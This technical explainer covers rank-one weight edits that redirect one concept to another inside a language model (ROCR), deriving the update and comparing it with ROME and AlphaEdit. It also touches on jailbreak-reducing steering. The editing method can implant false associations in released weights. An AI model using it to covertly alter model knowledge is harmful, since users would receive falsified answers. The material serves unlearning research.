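# Redirecting concepts in language models with rank-one weight edits, and the side effects

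## What does it mean to redirect a concept inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and its weights, the numbers set during training, store almost everything it can reproduce about the world. Concept redirection means changing some of those weights so that the model processes one concept as if it were another. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) used their method, Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), to edit the open model Llama3-8B-Instruct so that it treats the novelist Stephen King as Donald Trump. When they asked the edited model where King was born, it answered that "Stephen Trump, later known as Donald Trump" was born in Queens in 1946. King was actually born in Portland, Maine. In this example, King is the target concept, which the model is meant to stop recalling facts about, and Trump is the destination.

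Stephen King's birthplace is a harmless stand-in for knowledge a developer might want to remove, such as private details about a person or technical knowledge that helps someone do harm. Models pick up both from internet text, and the developer may find out only after training. By then, the knowledge can't be deleted like a row in a database, and training again from scratch would be very expensive. Unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model stop showing chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Most unlearning methods continue the training on texts about the target, and Ye and colleagues say the result depends heavily on how a question is worded. ROCR works from the target's name and a handful of sentences containing it.

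The direct evidence on ROCR comes from its authors' own paper. Much of the other evidence on rank-one edits is about editing single facts, which is narrower than redirecting a concept.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, for instance, becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

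Every layer adds two things to the hidden state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately, without looking at the others. For token $i$ at layer $l$,

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where $a_i^l$ is the output of attention and $m_i^l$ the output of the MLP. In its plainest form the MLP consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them:

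$$m_i^{l} = W_{\text{proj}}^{l}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{fc}}^{l}\,(a_i^{l} + h_i^{l-1})\right)$$

Some models use an extra matrix in the first half, but the last step is still multiplication by a single matrix, $W_{\text{proj}}$, which ROCR edits. Its input activation vector is called the key, $k$, and its output is called the value, $v = W_{\text{proj}}k$. Because the layer adds $v$ to the hidden state, anyone who can choose $v$ for a particular $k$ can choose where the hidden state moves when that key appears.

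### Where the knowledge about a name sits

The words "key" and "value" suggest a memory you can look things up in. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested how far this comparison holds in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. MLPs contain about two-thirds of the parameters in a transformer, the standard design for language models. In a 16-layer model, the researchers sampled 160 rows from the first matrices of the MLPs and collected the 25 text beginnings that activated each row most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every row, and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word, while those in the upper layers included topics such as television shows.

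The word "key" has two meanings in this work. In that study, a key is a row of the first matrix, and each key is paired with a value in the second matrix. In the editing literature, and from here on, the key is the whole activation vector entering the last matrix. The difference matters because a typical input in the study activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memory cells in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction matched that of no single cell. Stephen King is therefore probably represented by a pattern across many cells rather than by one cell, and an edit has to target that pattern.

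The second piece of the picture concerns names. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models, complete sentences like "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They found roughly this sequence:

1. Across the early layers, the hidden state at the last token of the name fills up with attributes of the thing named.
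2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last position in the sentence.
3. Attention at that position pulls the matching attribute out of the name's hidden state.

The edit uses the last token of the name because a token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last one has access to the whole name. "King" on its own could mean a chess piece, but at the last token of "Stephen King", attention may already have added information from "Stephen".

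To measure the filling-up, the researchers projected the hidden state onto the vocabulary and counted how many of its 50 highest-ranked tokens came from a list of words associated with the subject on Wikipedia. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the averaged token vectors before any layer had acted on them. Cancelling the early MLPs in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%, so the early MLPs add most of this information. Attention then often retrieves the answer. In 68.2% of the queries, at least one attention update at the final position had the right answer as its top token.

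If the later layers read King's birthplace, profession and books from one hidden state, replacing that state early should replace all of them, whatever the question. Ye and colleagues report that their edit works best in fairly shallow layers but gets weaker if the layer is too shallow. This is roughly what one would expect if the representation of the person takes a few layers to form.

The vocabulary projection, however, is only an approximation, and it is least reliable in early layers. The 2023 study also looked only at questions that the models already answered correctly. It found that in 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2, an attention head's own weights contained the link between subject and attribute, which doesn't fit a simple account of where knowledge is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) showed that editing weights in one place can change a fact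 that tracing methods locate in another, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the knowledge was.

Newer work gives the key-value view mixed support. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps this view and compares the MLP's own memories with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into readable features. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but finds that Qwen-based models rely more on attention to recall facts. This seems to weaken the claim that MLPs *store* facts more than it weakens the case for redirection, since an early MLP can still overwrite a hidden state that attention reads later. But Ye and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama and Mistral models, so for Qwen this is a guess.

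### What "rank-one" and "training-free" mean

The outer product of a column vector $u$ and a row vector $v^\top$ is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $u_i v_j$. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. Every row of an outer product is a multiple of $v^\top$, so an outer product has rank one unless all its entries are zero.

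Take a toy MLP whose keys and values have two numbers each:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let King's key be $(1,0)^\top$. The matrix returns the value $(4,0)^\top$. Suppose the value that would lead the model to Trump is $(1,3)^\top$. The difference is $(-3,3)^\top$, and the update is the outer product of that difference with King's key:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -3 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

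King's key now returns $(1,3)^\top$. Suppose Agatha Christie's key is $(0,1)^\top$, at right angles to King's. It still returns $(1,2)^\top$, as it did before the edit. But if another horror writer has the key $(0.6, 0.8)^\top$, which partly overlaps with King's, his value moves from $(3.2, 1.6)^\top$ to $(1.4, 3.4)^\top$. That is 60% of the shift in King's value, so the edit has unintentionally moved this writer part of the way to Trump. Real keys often overlap, and much of the mathematics in this field deals with this problem.

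A rank-one update takes few numbers to describe, but it may change nearly every weight in a matrix. In the 16-layer model above, the matrix is 1,024 by 4,096, so two vectors with a total of 5,120 numbers describe an update to about 4.2 million weights. The update can respond to only one direction among the keys. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of an update can help an investigator find out which layer someone has edited.

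A method is training-free if it computes the new weights from forward passes (running text through the model) and matrix algebra, without gradient descent on the weights. Gradient descent is the step-by-step error reduction used in ordinary training. One ROCR edit took 21 seconds on a single A100 graphics processor, while the slowest rival method took up to 40 minutes. ROCR also needs statistics from 100,000 Wikipedia entries, which the developer computes once per model before editing.

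### From associative memories to ROCR

The toy example is older than it looks. In 1972 Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each described how a matrix can act as an associative memory. One adds up the outer products of all the pairs to be stored,

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

and, if the keys have length one and stand at right angles to each other, multiplying by any $k_j$ returns exactly $v_j$, since all the other terms cancel. A year later Kohonen and Ruohonen dealt with overlapping keys by choosing the matrix that makes the total squared error smallest.

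Any matrix can be read as a key-value memory. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) goes further and writes any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a key-value system over its training data. So calling a layer a memory is close to a mathematical identity and proves little. Experiments have to show whether its keys correspond to concepts that people care about.

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, showed that layers in image generators often act as associative memories. Earlier work had built such memories, and they asked how to overwrite one entry in an existing memory while disturbing the others as little as possible. The solution was a rank-one update. In a generator of church pictures, they used it to replace domes with trees. The edit correctly changed 48.65% of the dome pixels, compared with 10.16% when they fine-tuned all the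 weights, and it changed the rest of the image far less. When they turned domes into spires, the edit correctly changed 92.03%. Santurkar and colleagues applied the idea to image classifiers in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), making a network treat wooden wheels as ordinary ones. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) still builds on rank-one edits of classifiers.

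Kevin Meng and colleagues brought the method to language models as ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Each ROME edit changes a single fact, and edits worked best in middle layers at the last token of the subject. ROME finds the value to insert by gradient descent, with the model's weights held fixed, so it is not strictly training-free. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

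Two offshoots came closer to redirection because they took the new output from another representation inside the model. In *Rank-One Editing of Encoder-Decoder Models*, Raunak and Menezes (2022) mapped a word's representation in a mistranslated sentence onto its representation in a correctly translated one, in a machine translation model. In *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization*, Tewel, Gal and colleagues (2023) taught an image generator about a particular teddy bear, Hugsy, and tied part of Hugsy's representation to that of teddy bears in general.

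*AlphaEdit* (2024) then added null-space projection, which removes from an update every direction used by the keys one wants to preserve. ROCR combines this projection with ROME's edit location, the last token of a name, and computes the value from the model's hidden state for a different person.

### Facts, concepts and passing activations

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Stephen King, born in, Portland). A fact edit should change only the object. A perfect edit might change King's birthplace to Seattle, but the model would still describe him as a horror novelist who wrote *Carrie*. A concept redirection replaces the subject, so birthplace, profession and books should all change.

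Redirecting a concept is mechanically similar to editing a fact. ROME and ROCR both take their key from the last token of the name, and both change the matrix that this key enters. But ROME searches for a value that makes the model produce one chosen answer, while ROCR takes its value from the destination's hidden state without using any particular question. Findings about fact edits should therefore carry over reasonably well to redirection when they concern the key, such as how far an edit spreads to similar names, but much less when they concern what the model says about the edited subject.

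Steering changes a model's hidden states while it generates text, without changing its weights. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the activation at each generated token into one of 800 learned patterns. If the pattern is associated with harmful responses, the system rotates the activation toward the nearest pattern associated with safe ones. This too redirects one internal pattern toward a harmless one, but the process repeats at every token. On one set of prompts for the model Qwen3-8B, the rate of successful attacks fell from 87.3% to 30.6%, while refusals of originally safe requests rose only from 24.8% to 25.4%. A blunter form of steering that adds the same "refusal" direction everywhere stopped all the attacks but raised refusals of the safe requests to 96.5%.

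An operator can switch steering off or use it only for some users. A weight edit needs no extra code at run time and is saved in the model file. This matters for a developer who releases the weights, because anyone who downloads them can leave out the steering code but would have to find the edit and undo it.

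## How does the edit turn one concept into another?

To redirect Stephen King to Donald Trump, ROCR needs King's key, the difference between the two men's hidden states, and a projection matrix $P$ that limits the effect on other knowledge. The developer gets the key and the hidden states by running a few sentences through the unedited model, then calculates the new weights with a formula.

### Recording King's key

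Ye and colleagues put the target's name into five sentences and format each one as a chat message, with the markers that an instruction-tuned model normally receives around a user's text. They run the sentences through the model and record the key at the last token of the name, at a chosen layer $l$. The average of the five keys is $k_f$, where $f$ stands for "forget":

$$k_f = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} k_j, \qquad k_j = \sigma\!\left(W_{\text{fc}}\,(a_j + h_j^{l-1})\right)$$

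Here $a_j$ and $h_j^{l-1}$ are the attention output and the incoming hidden state at that token in sentence $j$. Attention adds information from earlier words in the sentence, so "King" gets a slightly different key after "I bought a novel by Stephen" than after "Where was Stephen". Averaging the five keys keeps what they share and weakens whatever is specific to one sentence.

The chat format is meant to make the keys resemble those in real use. It probably matters, since the opening markers come before the name and can affect the keys through attention. Ye and colleagues don't report how the result changes with more sentences or with plain text.

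### Computing the new value

The same five sentences also give $h_f$, King's average hidden state after layer $l$. Sentences with Trump's name give $h_t$, the average hidden state of the destination. (The $t$ comes from "redirection target", the paper's name for the destination.) King's old value is $v_f = Wk_f$, where $W$ is the last matrix of the MLP. The new value is

$$v_r = v_f + (h_t - h_f)$$

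The reason for this choice is that a layer adds the MLP's value to everything already in the hidden state. If one takes the old value out of King's hidden state and puts the new one in, the result is Trump's hidden state:

$$(h_f - v_f) + v_r = h_t$$

This holds exactly for the averages. Multiplication by $W$ is linear, so the value for the average key equals the average of the five values.

In the toy model from the previous section, King's key $(1,0)^\top$ returned the value $(4,0)^\top$, and the value that led to Trump was $(1,3)^\top$. Suppose King's hidden state after the layer is $(6,1)^\top$ and Trump's is $(3,4)^\top$. Then

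$$v_r = \begin{pmatrix}4\\0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}6\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

The rest of King's hidden state is $(2,1)^\top$, and adding $(1,3)^\top$ to it gives $(3,4)^\top$, which is where Trump is.

By the time layer $l$ acts, earlier layers have already added information about King to the hidden state. Subtracting $h_f$ cancels that information, at least on average, whereas the simpler method of inserting the value that the MLP returns for Trump would leave it there. In principle, any vector of the right size could serve as $h_t$, though the choice affects what the edited model answers.

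### Solving for the weight change

The remaining step is to find a weight change $\Delta$ that brings $(W+\Delta)k_f$ close to $v_r$ while other keys keep their values. Ye and colleagues first write this as a trade-off between two squared errors, one for King's key and one for a large collection of other keys. They then replace the second error with the null-space projection $P$ for those other keys. The algebra uses only the facts that $P$ is symmetric and that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.

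The problem is now to choose $\tilde\Delta$ so as to minimise

$$\left\|(W + \tilde\Delta P)k_f - v_r\right\|^2 + \left\|\tilde\Delta P\right\|^2$$

The first term measures how far King's value is from the intended one, and the second penalises large weight changes. This form comes from *AlphaEdit*, which also has a third term that protects earlier edits to the same model. ROCR leaves out the third term, and the main tests edit only one target at a time.

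Write $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$ for the change that is actually added to the weights, and $R = v_r - v_f = h_t - h_f$ for the intended shift. At the minimum the derivative is zero:

$$(\Delta k_f - R)\,k_f^\top P + \Delta = 0$$

Collecting the terms with $\Delta$ gives $\Delta\,(k_f k_f^\top P + I) = R\,k_f^\top P$, and hence the solution in the ROCR paper:

$$\Delta = R\,k_f^\top P\left(k_f k_f^\top P + I\right)^{-1}$$

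It isn't obvious from this that $\Delta$ has rank one, and the inverse looks expensive. A key in Llama3-8B has 14,336 entries, so the matrix in brackets has more than 200 million. But that matrix is only the identity plus an outer product, and the Sherman-Morrison identity gives the inverse of any such matrix (when it exists):

$$(I + uw^\top)^{-1} = I - \frac{uw^\top}{1 + w^\top u}$$

Set $u = k_f$ and $w^\top = k_f^\top P$, and call their product $s = k_f^\top P k_f$. Then

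$$\Delta = R\,k_f^\top P - \frac{s}{1+s}\,R\,k_f^\top P = \frac{R\,k_f^\top P}{1+s}$$

$R$ is a column vector, $k_f^\top P$ is a row vector and $1+s$ is a number. So $\Delta$ is an outer product, and the developer can compute it without inverting a matrix.

*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) gives the AlphaEdit update for several keys at once. If the keys are the columns of a matrix $K$ and the intended shifts are the columns of $R$, the update is $R\,(I + K^\top P K)^{-1}K^\top P$. The matrix in parentheses is just the number $1+s$ when there is one key. Editing ten keys together could produce an update of rank up to ten.

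### The shift is incomplete

Multiplying the update by King's key shows how far his value actually moves:

$$\Delta k_f = \frac{s}{1+s}\,R$$

The fraction is always below one. The edit produces about 9% of the intended shift at $s = 0.1$, half at $s = 1$, and 90% at $s = 9$.

If $P$ in the toy model protects Agatha Christie's key $(0,1)^\top$ and leaves King's key $(1,0)^\top$ untouched, then $s = 1$, and King's hidden state moves from $(6,1)^\top$ to $(4.5, 2.5)^\top$, halfway to Trump. The simple outer product in the previous section moved it all the way to Trump because it didn't penalize the size of the change. If King's key were three times as long, $s$ would be 9.

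In general, $s$ is the squared length of what remains of the key after the projection, so the edit is weak if the key is short or lies mostly in the protected directions. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the second problem for AlphaEdit, where the projection shrinks the effective update most when the edited key shares a large component with the existing keys. Ye and colleagues build $P$ from Wikipedia text and test on famous people. The keys of famous people plausibly overlap with the protected directions more than those of obscure people do, but this is a guess.

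Dividing by $s$ instead of $1+s$ would give King's average key the full shift, but it could make the weight change very large. If $s$ were 0.01, the change would be ten times as large as $R$, measured by the root of the summed squares of the entries. With the penalty, it would be about a tenth of $R$. A very large weight change would also move any other key that overlaps even slightly with King's projected key. The penalty limits this damage by weakening the edit when the projection leaves little of the key. A penalty with weight $\lambda$ would deliver the share $s/(\lambda + s)$ of the shift. The published formula sets $\lambda$ to 1, and the paper reports neither another setting nor any value of $s$.

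This leaves open whether the edit moves King's hidden state all the way to Trump's or only part of the way. The answer "Stephen Trump, later known as Donald Trump" could come from a partial shift, but a complete shift at "King" might produce the same blend, because the token "Stephen" has its own hidden state, which the edit doesn't target, and the model can also copy the first name from the question.

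The closest measurements come from *MetaKE*, in which Liu, Gao and Wu (2026) derive the same kind of shortfall for fact editors, including AlphaEdit. In a simplified model of one edit, the update produces a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the planned shift, and for AlphaEdit $\rho$ equals $s$ if the model has not been edited before. They calculated $\rho$ for 500 requests. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions and answers, the 95th percentile of $\rho$ was 48.9 times the 5th. On CounterFact, a set of requests to insert false facts, it was about 4 to 5 times the 5th.

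If the lowest value in such a spread were 0.5, the edit would deliver a third of the shift there and 96% at 48.9 times that value. If $s$ varies as much between people as $\rho$ does between the questions in ZsRE, ROCR might redirect one person almost completely and another much less with the same settings.

An edit can succeed even when the shift is incomplete. Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit still fell clearly short of the planned shift after editing, yet on Llama3-8B it had a success rate of 99.23% on CounterFact and 94.27% on ZsRE. Their own method, which accounts for the shortfall when choosing the value, raised these figures only modestly, to 99.97% and 96.84%.

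The flaw may matter more for redirection. A fact edit succeeds once a single answer becomes more likely than the alternatives, but a partial redirection may leave some of the facts about King intact. The developer can compute $s$ before editing, so it would be easy to report it for each target and check whether the targets with low values are the ones the model still recalls.

### Sentences that differ from the average

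The formula is built around an average, and no user types an average sentence. Suppose a question gives the last token of King's name the key $k$ and the hidden state $h$. After the edit, the hidden state at that layer is

$$h' = h + \frac{k_f^\top P k}{1+s}\,(h_t - h_f)$$

The shift has the same direction in every sentence, but its size depends on how strongly $k$ overlaps with King's projected average key.

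Suppose first that the fraction is exactly one. Let $h = h_f + e$, where $e$ is the difference between this mention of King and the average one. The edit turns $h$ into $h_t + e$, which is Trump's average hidden state plus everything particular to this sentence about King. In the toy model, a mention at $(6.5, 1.2)^\top$ would move to $(3.5, 4.2)^\top$, with the same offset from the average Trump as it had from the average King.

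Keeping $e$ is partly useful because it may contain information about the sentence that later layers need for a sensible reply. But if the user writes "the author of *Carrie*, Stephen King", $e$ may also contain something about horror novels, which the edit cannot remove. Later layers can also read the word *Carrie* directly from its own tokens.

The size of the shift also varies between mentions. The five sentences behind $k_f$ get, on average, exactly $s/(1+s)$ of the shift, so unless all five overlap equally with the average key, some get more and others less. With $s = 9$, an average mention of King gets 90% of the shift, while a mention whose overlap $k_f^\top P k$ is only 5 gets 50%. A misspelling, a middle name or an unusual context could weaken the overlap. Variation among the five sentences also lowers $s$, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged,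 leaving the average key shorter than a typical key.

One example from Ye and colleagues tests this, perhaps by accident. The prompt mentions "Kings stories" of horror and suspense, without a first name or an apostrophe, and asks where he was born. The edited model replied about "tweets and public statements", so the redirection had some effect even though the prompt lacked the full name. But the reply opened with "Stephen King", and the edited weights also process the text the model generates. The full name in the reply could therefore have triggered the redirection, so the example doesn't show whether "Kings" alone would have been enough.

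### Which layers to edit

Ye and colleagues edited different layers of Llama3-8B-Instruct and measured how well the model forgot its targets. They found that shallow layers worked best, though not the very first ones. They suggest that an early edit interferes with more of the model's processing.

An edit at layer 20 changes King's hidden state only for the layers above it. Attention in the first 20 layers still reads the original state and may copy his birthplace to the last token of the question before the edit takes effect. An edit at layer 5 leaves far fewer layers where this can happen.

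In the main experiments, ROCR edits layers 4, 5 and 6. Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so most of them come after the edit. But the formulas describe an edit to a single layer, and the paper doesn't say how the shift is divided among the three or link to code that would show this. That makes the results hard to reproduce, because the plausible ways of dividing the shift differ a lot.

Suppose $s = 1$ at all three layers, and suppose that each shift passes unchanged to the next layer. These are simplifications, but they give a sense of the range:

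- The developer edits the layers in order and measures the remaining gap between King and Trump again before each edit. Each edit closes half of the gap, so 87.5% of the shift arrives in total.
- The developer records all keys and hidden states on the unedited model and applies the full formula at every layer. If the keys stayed the same, three half-shifts would add up to 150%, and King would overshoot Trump.
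- The developer plans for a third of the remaining gap at layer 4, half at layer 5 and all of it at layer 6. Each edit delivers half of what the developer planned, and the total comes to about 69%.

The overshoot in the second case would probably be smaller in practice. Once the edit at layer 4 moves King towards Trump, King's keys at layers 5 and 6 also change and may no longer match the ones the developer recorded.

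Fact editors commonly compute the desired change at the last of the layers they edit and spread it over all of them. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-Then-Edit Model Editing* finds that this introduces errors into the weight changes and makes the edits less precise, and that the errors grow with the distance over which the editor spreads the change. If ROCR does something similar, its use of three neighbouring layers should at least keep that distance short.

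In the main experiments, ROCR adds a separate rank-one matrix at each of three layers, which may also compensate for the incomplete shift at each one. The share $s/(1+s)$ describes a single edited layer, not the total effect of all three.

### Running time

Redirecting a concept takes two forward passes, one for the target and one for the destination, followed by the matrix algebra. On an A100, ROCR took 21 seconds per target. The fastest of four trained methods took about 6 times as long (2 minutes 7 seconds), and the slowest took about 115 times as long (40 minutes 18 seconds).

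Two of the competing methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), train the model to make texts about the target less likely. Rejection tuning trains it to refuse to answer questions about the target, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer a refusal to the original answer. DPO was the slowest. Both DPO and NPO need a reference model during training, which increases the computing resources they need.

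All four ran for five epochs, or passes through the training data. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices whose product is added to those weights. The LoRA rank was 8, so these methods also make low-rank changes. ROCR is faster because it calculates the change directly, while the others need many training steps to find it.

The comparison leaves out a large amount of work on each side. For the trained methods, it excludes building the training data. The benchmark supplies more than 300 training samples per target in each of its formats, and someone has to produce such samples for every new target. Ye and colleagues call the comparison somewhat unfair to ROCR for this reason.

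ROCR's 21 seconds exclude the one-off pass over 100,000 Wikipedia entries that produces the statistics for $P$. Ye and colleagues call this pass the only computationally intensive part of the process but don't say how long it took. AlphaEdit and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once, use similar statistics. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) puts the time to compute those from 100,000 samples at roughly 56 hours for Llama3-8B-Instruct on a single A100.

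If ROCR's pass took equally long, a developer starting from nothing would have to redirect about 84 targets before ROCR became faster overall than the slowest trained method, and about 1,900 before it became faster than the fastest. These numbers are rough because the time depends on how many layers the statistics cover and how long the texts are. They also leave out the work of preparing training data for the trained methods. ROCR may well be slower for someone who wants to remove one person from one model and already has the training texts.

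## Why should other concepts stay the same, and when do they not?

The matrix that ROCR edits processes every token of every text, not only Stephen King's name. When it receives another key $k'$, such as the one at the last token of "Agatha Christie", the weight change adds

$$\Delta k' = \frac{k_f^\top P k'}{1+s}\,R$$

to the value it returns. This is the formula for an unusual mention of King, applied to a different name. $R$ is still the shift from King to Trump, so at this layer every side effect is a push in that one direction, or in the opposite direction if the overlap is negative.

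The edit is safe for Christie if the overlap $k_f^\top P k'$ is close to zero, and the harm grows as the overlap grows. Keys of different names often have a lot in common, so an editing method needs a way to ignore the common part. ROME and AlphaEdit do this differently, and ROCR follows AlphaEdit.

### ROME's soft protection

Among all matrices $\hat W$ that return exactly the new value $v_*$ for the new key $k_*$, ROME picks the one that changes the old values least:

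$$\text{minimise } \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The columns of $K$ are the keys already in use, and the columns of $V$ are their values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* gives the solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}, \qquad C = KK^\top$$

The edit must map the new key $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$, and it does, because the denominator cancels when $\hat W$ is multiplied by $k_*$. The matrix $C$ limits changes to the old keys' outputs but doesn't rule them out. $C$ is the uncentered covariance of the old keys, which ROME estimates from Wikipedia text. When many old keys have large components along a direction, $C$ is large in that direction and $C^{-1}$ is small, so the update has little effect on inputs along it.

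Suppose a hundred old keys are $(1,0)^\top$ and one is $(0,1)^\top$. Then $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. For the new key $(1,1)^\top$, the vector $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(0.01, 1)^\top$. The edit moves the outputs for the hundred keys by about 1% of the intended shift and the output for the single key by about 99%. Without $C$, all of these outputs would move by 50%, so ROME protects common keys but changes the outputs for rare ones more.

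ROME uses gradient descent to search for a value $v_*$ that makes the new answer likely and keeps the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" the same, so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing. The second aim does not apply to ROCR, because its edit is meant to change what the model takes King to be.

### Null-space projection

AlphaEdit tries to replace the soft protection with a guarantee. It collects the keys to be preserved as the columns of a matrix $K_0$ and computes the singular value decomposition

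$$K_0K_0^\top = U\Sigma U^\top$$

Each column of $U$ is a direction, and the matching number on the diagonal of $\Sigma$, its singular value, measures how much the preserved keys use that direction. If the number is zero, none of them has any component there. AlphaEdit puts these unused directions into a matrix $U_0$ and sets

$$P = U_0U_0^\top$$

Multiplying a key by $P$ keeps only its components in the unused directions. The preserved keys have no such components, so $PK_0 = 0$. An update of the form $\tilde\Delta P$ therefore doesn't change the values for these keys, however large $\tilde\Delta$ is.

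ROME and AlphaEdit are more similar than they look from their formulas. Both measure the overlap between two keys direction by direction. ROME gives a direction with singular value $\sigma$ the weight $1/\sigma$, while AlphaEdit gives it a weight of either one or zero.

### A worked example

Let the preserved key be $(1,0,0)^\top$, the target key $(1,2,0)^\top$, and the key of an unprotected neighbour $(1,1,1)^\top$. The preserved key lies along the first direction, so $P = \operatorname{diag}(0,1,1)$. The projected target key is then $(0,2,0)^\top$, and $s = 4$. The preserved, target and neighbour keys have overlaps of 0, 4 and 2 with the projected target key. Each key receives its overlap divided by $1+s = 5$ as a share of $R$, which gives 0, 4/5 and 2/5.

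ROME's result depends on $C$. If $C$ is the identity, it contains no information about which directions are in use. In the last column, $C$ has 100, 1 and 1 on its diagonal, as it would if the first direction were very common.

| Key | ROCR | ROME, $C$ = identity | ROME, first direction common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved $(1,0,0)^\top$ | 0% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Target $(1,2,0)^\top$ | 80% | 100% | 100% |
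| Neighbour $(1,1,1)^\top$ | 40% | 60% | 50% |

ROCR moves the neighbour much less than ROME does with an uninformative $C$, partly because it also moves the target less. The neighbour moves 50% as far as the target under ROCR and 60% as far under ROME. With a realistic $C$, ROME's figure also falls to 50%, and the preserved key hardly moves. So the projection's main advantage over a good covariance estimate is the exact zero in the first row, which is hard to get in a real model.

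### Real keys leave almost no direction unused

Ye and colleagues describe $P$ as a projection onto directions with singular values of zero. Taken literally, this would probably stop the edit from working. In Llama3-8B, even one key from each of the 100,000 Wikipedia entries would give about seven times as many keys as dimensions, and that many keys would probably use every direction at least slightly. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that $K_0K_0^\top$ typically has full rank, so no singular value is exactly zero. $P$ would then be a matrix of zeros, $s$ would be zero, and the edit would not change King.

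AlphaEdit avoids this by treating singular values below a cutoff as zero. Liu and colleagues give 0.02 as an example. ROCR must use some cutoff too, since its edits have an effect, but the paper doesn't give its value.

A cutoff above zero can allow the edit to move preserved keys. Suppose we change the example to have two preserved keys, $(1, 0.1, 0)^\top$ and $(1, -0.1, 0)^\top$. The average of their outer products has singular values 1, 0.01 and 0. With a strict cutoff at zero, only the third direction counts as unused. The target key $(1,2,0)^\top$ has no component there, so the edit does nothing. With a cutoff of 0.02, the second direction also counts as unused. The target again gets 80% of the shift, but the first preserved key moves by 4% of $R$, and the second by 4% in the opposite direction.

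How strict a cutoff of 0.02 is depends on how the developer scales the matrix, because a sum over all keys has far larger singular values than an average. If the matrix is an average, the cutoff allows directions in which the preserved keys have a typical component of up to 0.14. Each such component is small, but thousands of directions may fall below the cutoff, and an edit can use them all at once.

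To measure what gets through, Liu and colleagues define knowledge leakage as the total change in the values of the preserved keys,

$$\left\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\right\|_F$$

where $V_0$ holds the old values and the norm is the root of the summed squares of all entries. Over 2,000 successive fact edits to Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which doesn't use a projection. The experiment doesn't give the leakage of a single concept redirection, but it contradicts the idea that the preserved keys are safe by construction.

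Their remedy keeps $P$ and restores the penalty for changing the preserved values. Directions above the cutoff still get a weight of zero, while a direction below it gets the weight $1/(\lambda_2 + \lambda_1\sigma)$, where $\lambda_2$ penalises large weight changes and $\lambda_1$ penalises leakage. This combines AlphaEdit's hard cutoff with something close to ROME's gradual weighting. In principle, ROCR could use this remedy with little extra computation, because it needs only the Wikipedia statistics that ROCR already computes.

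Two other recent papers also treat the projection as approximate. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), on merging edits from several users, attributes this to estimating the null space from a finite sample of keys. *EvoEdit* (2025) updates the projection as edits accumulate and proves a bound on the error that the cutoff introduces.

### How much does the projection contribute?

AlphaEdit's default projection may constrain an edit very little. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the projection $P$ was almost the identity matrix, because only a few dozen directions exceeded the cutoff.

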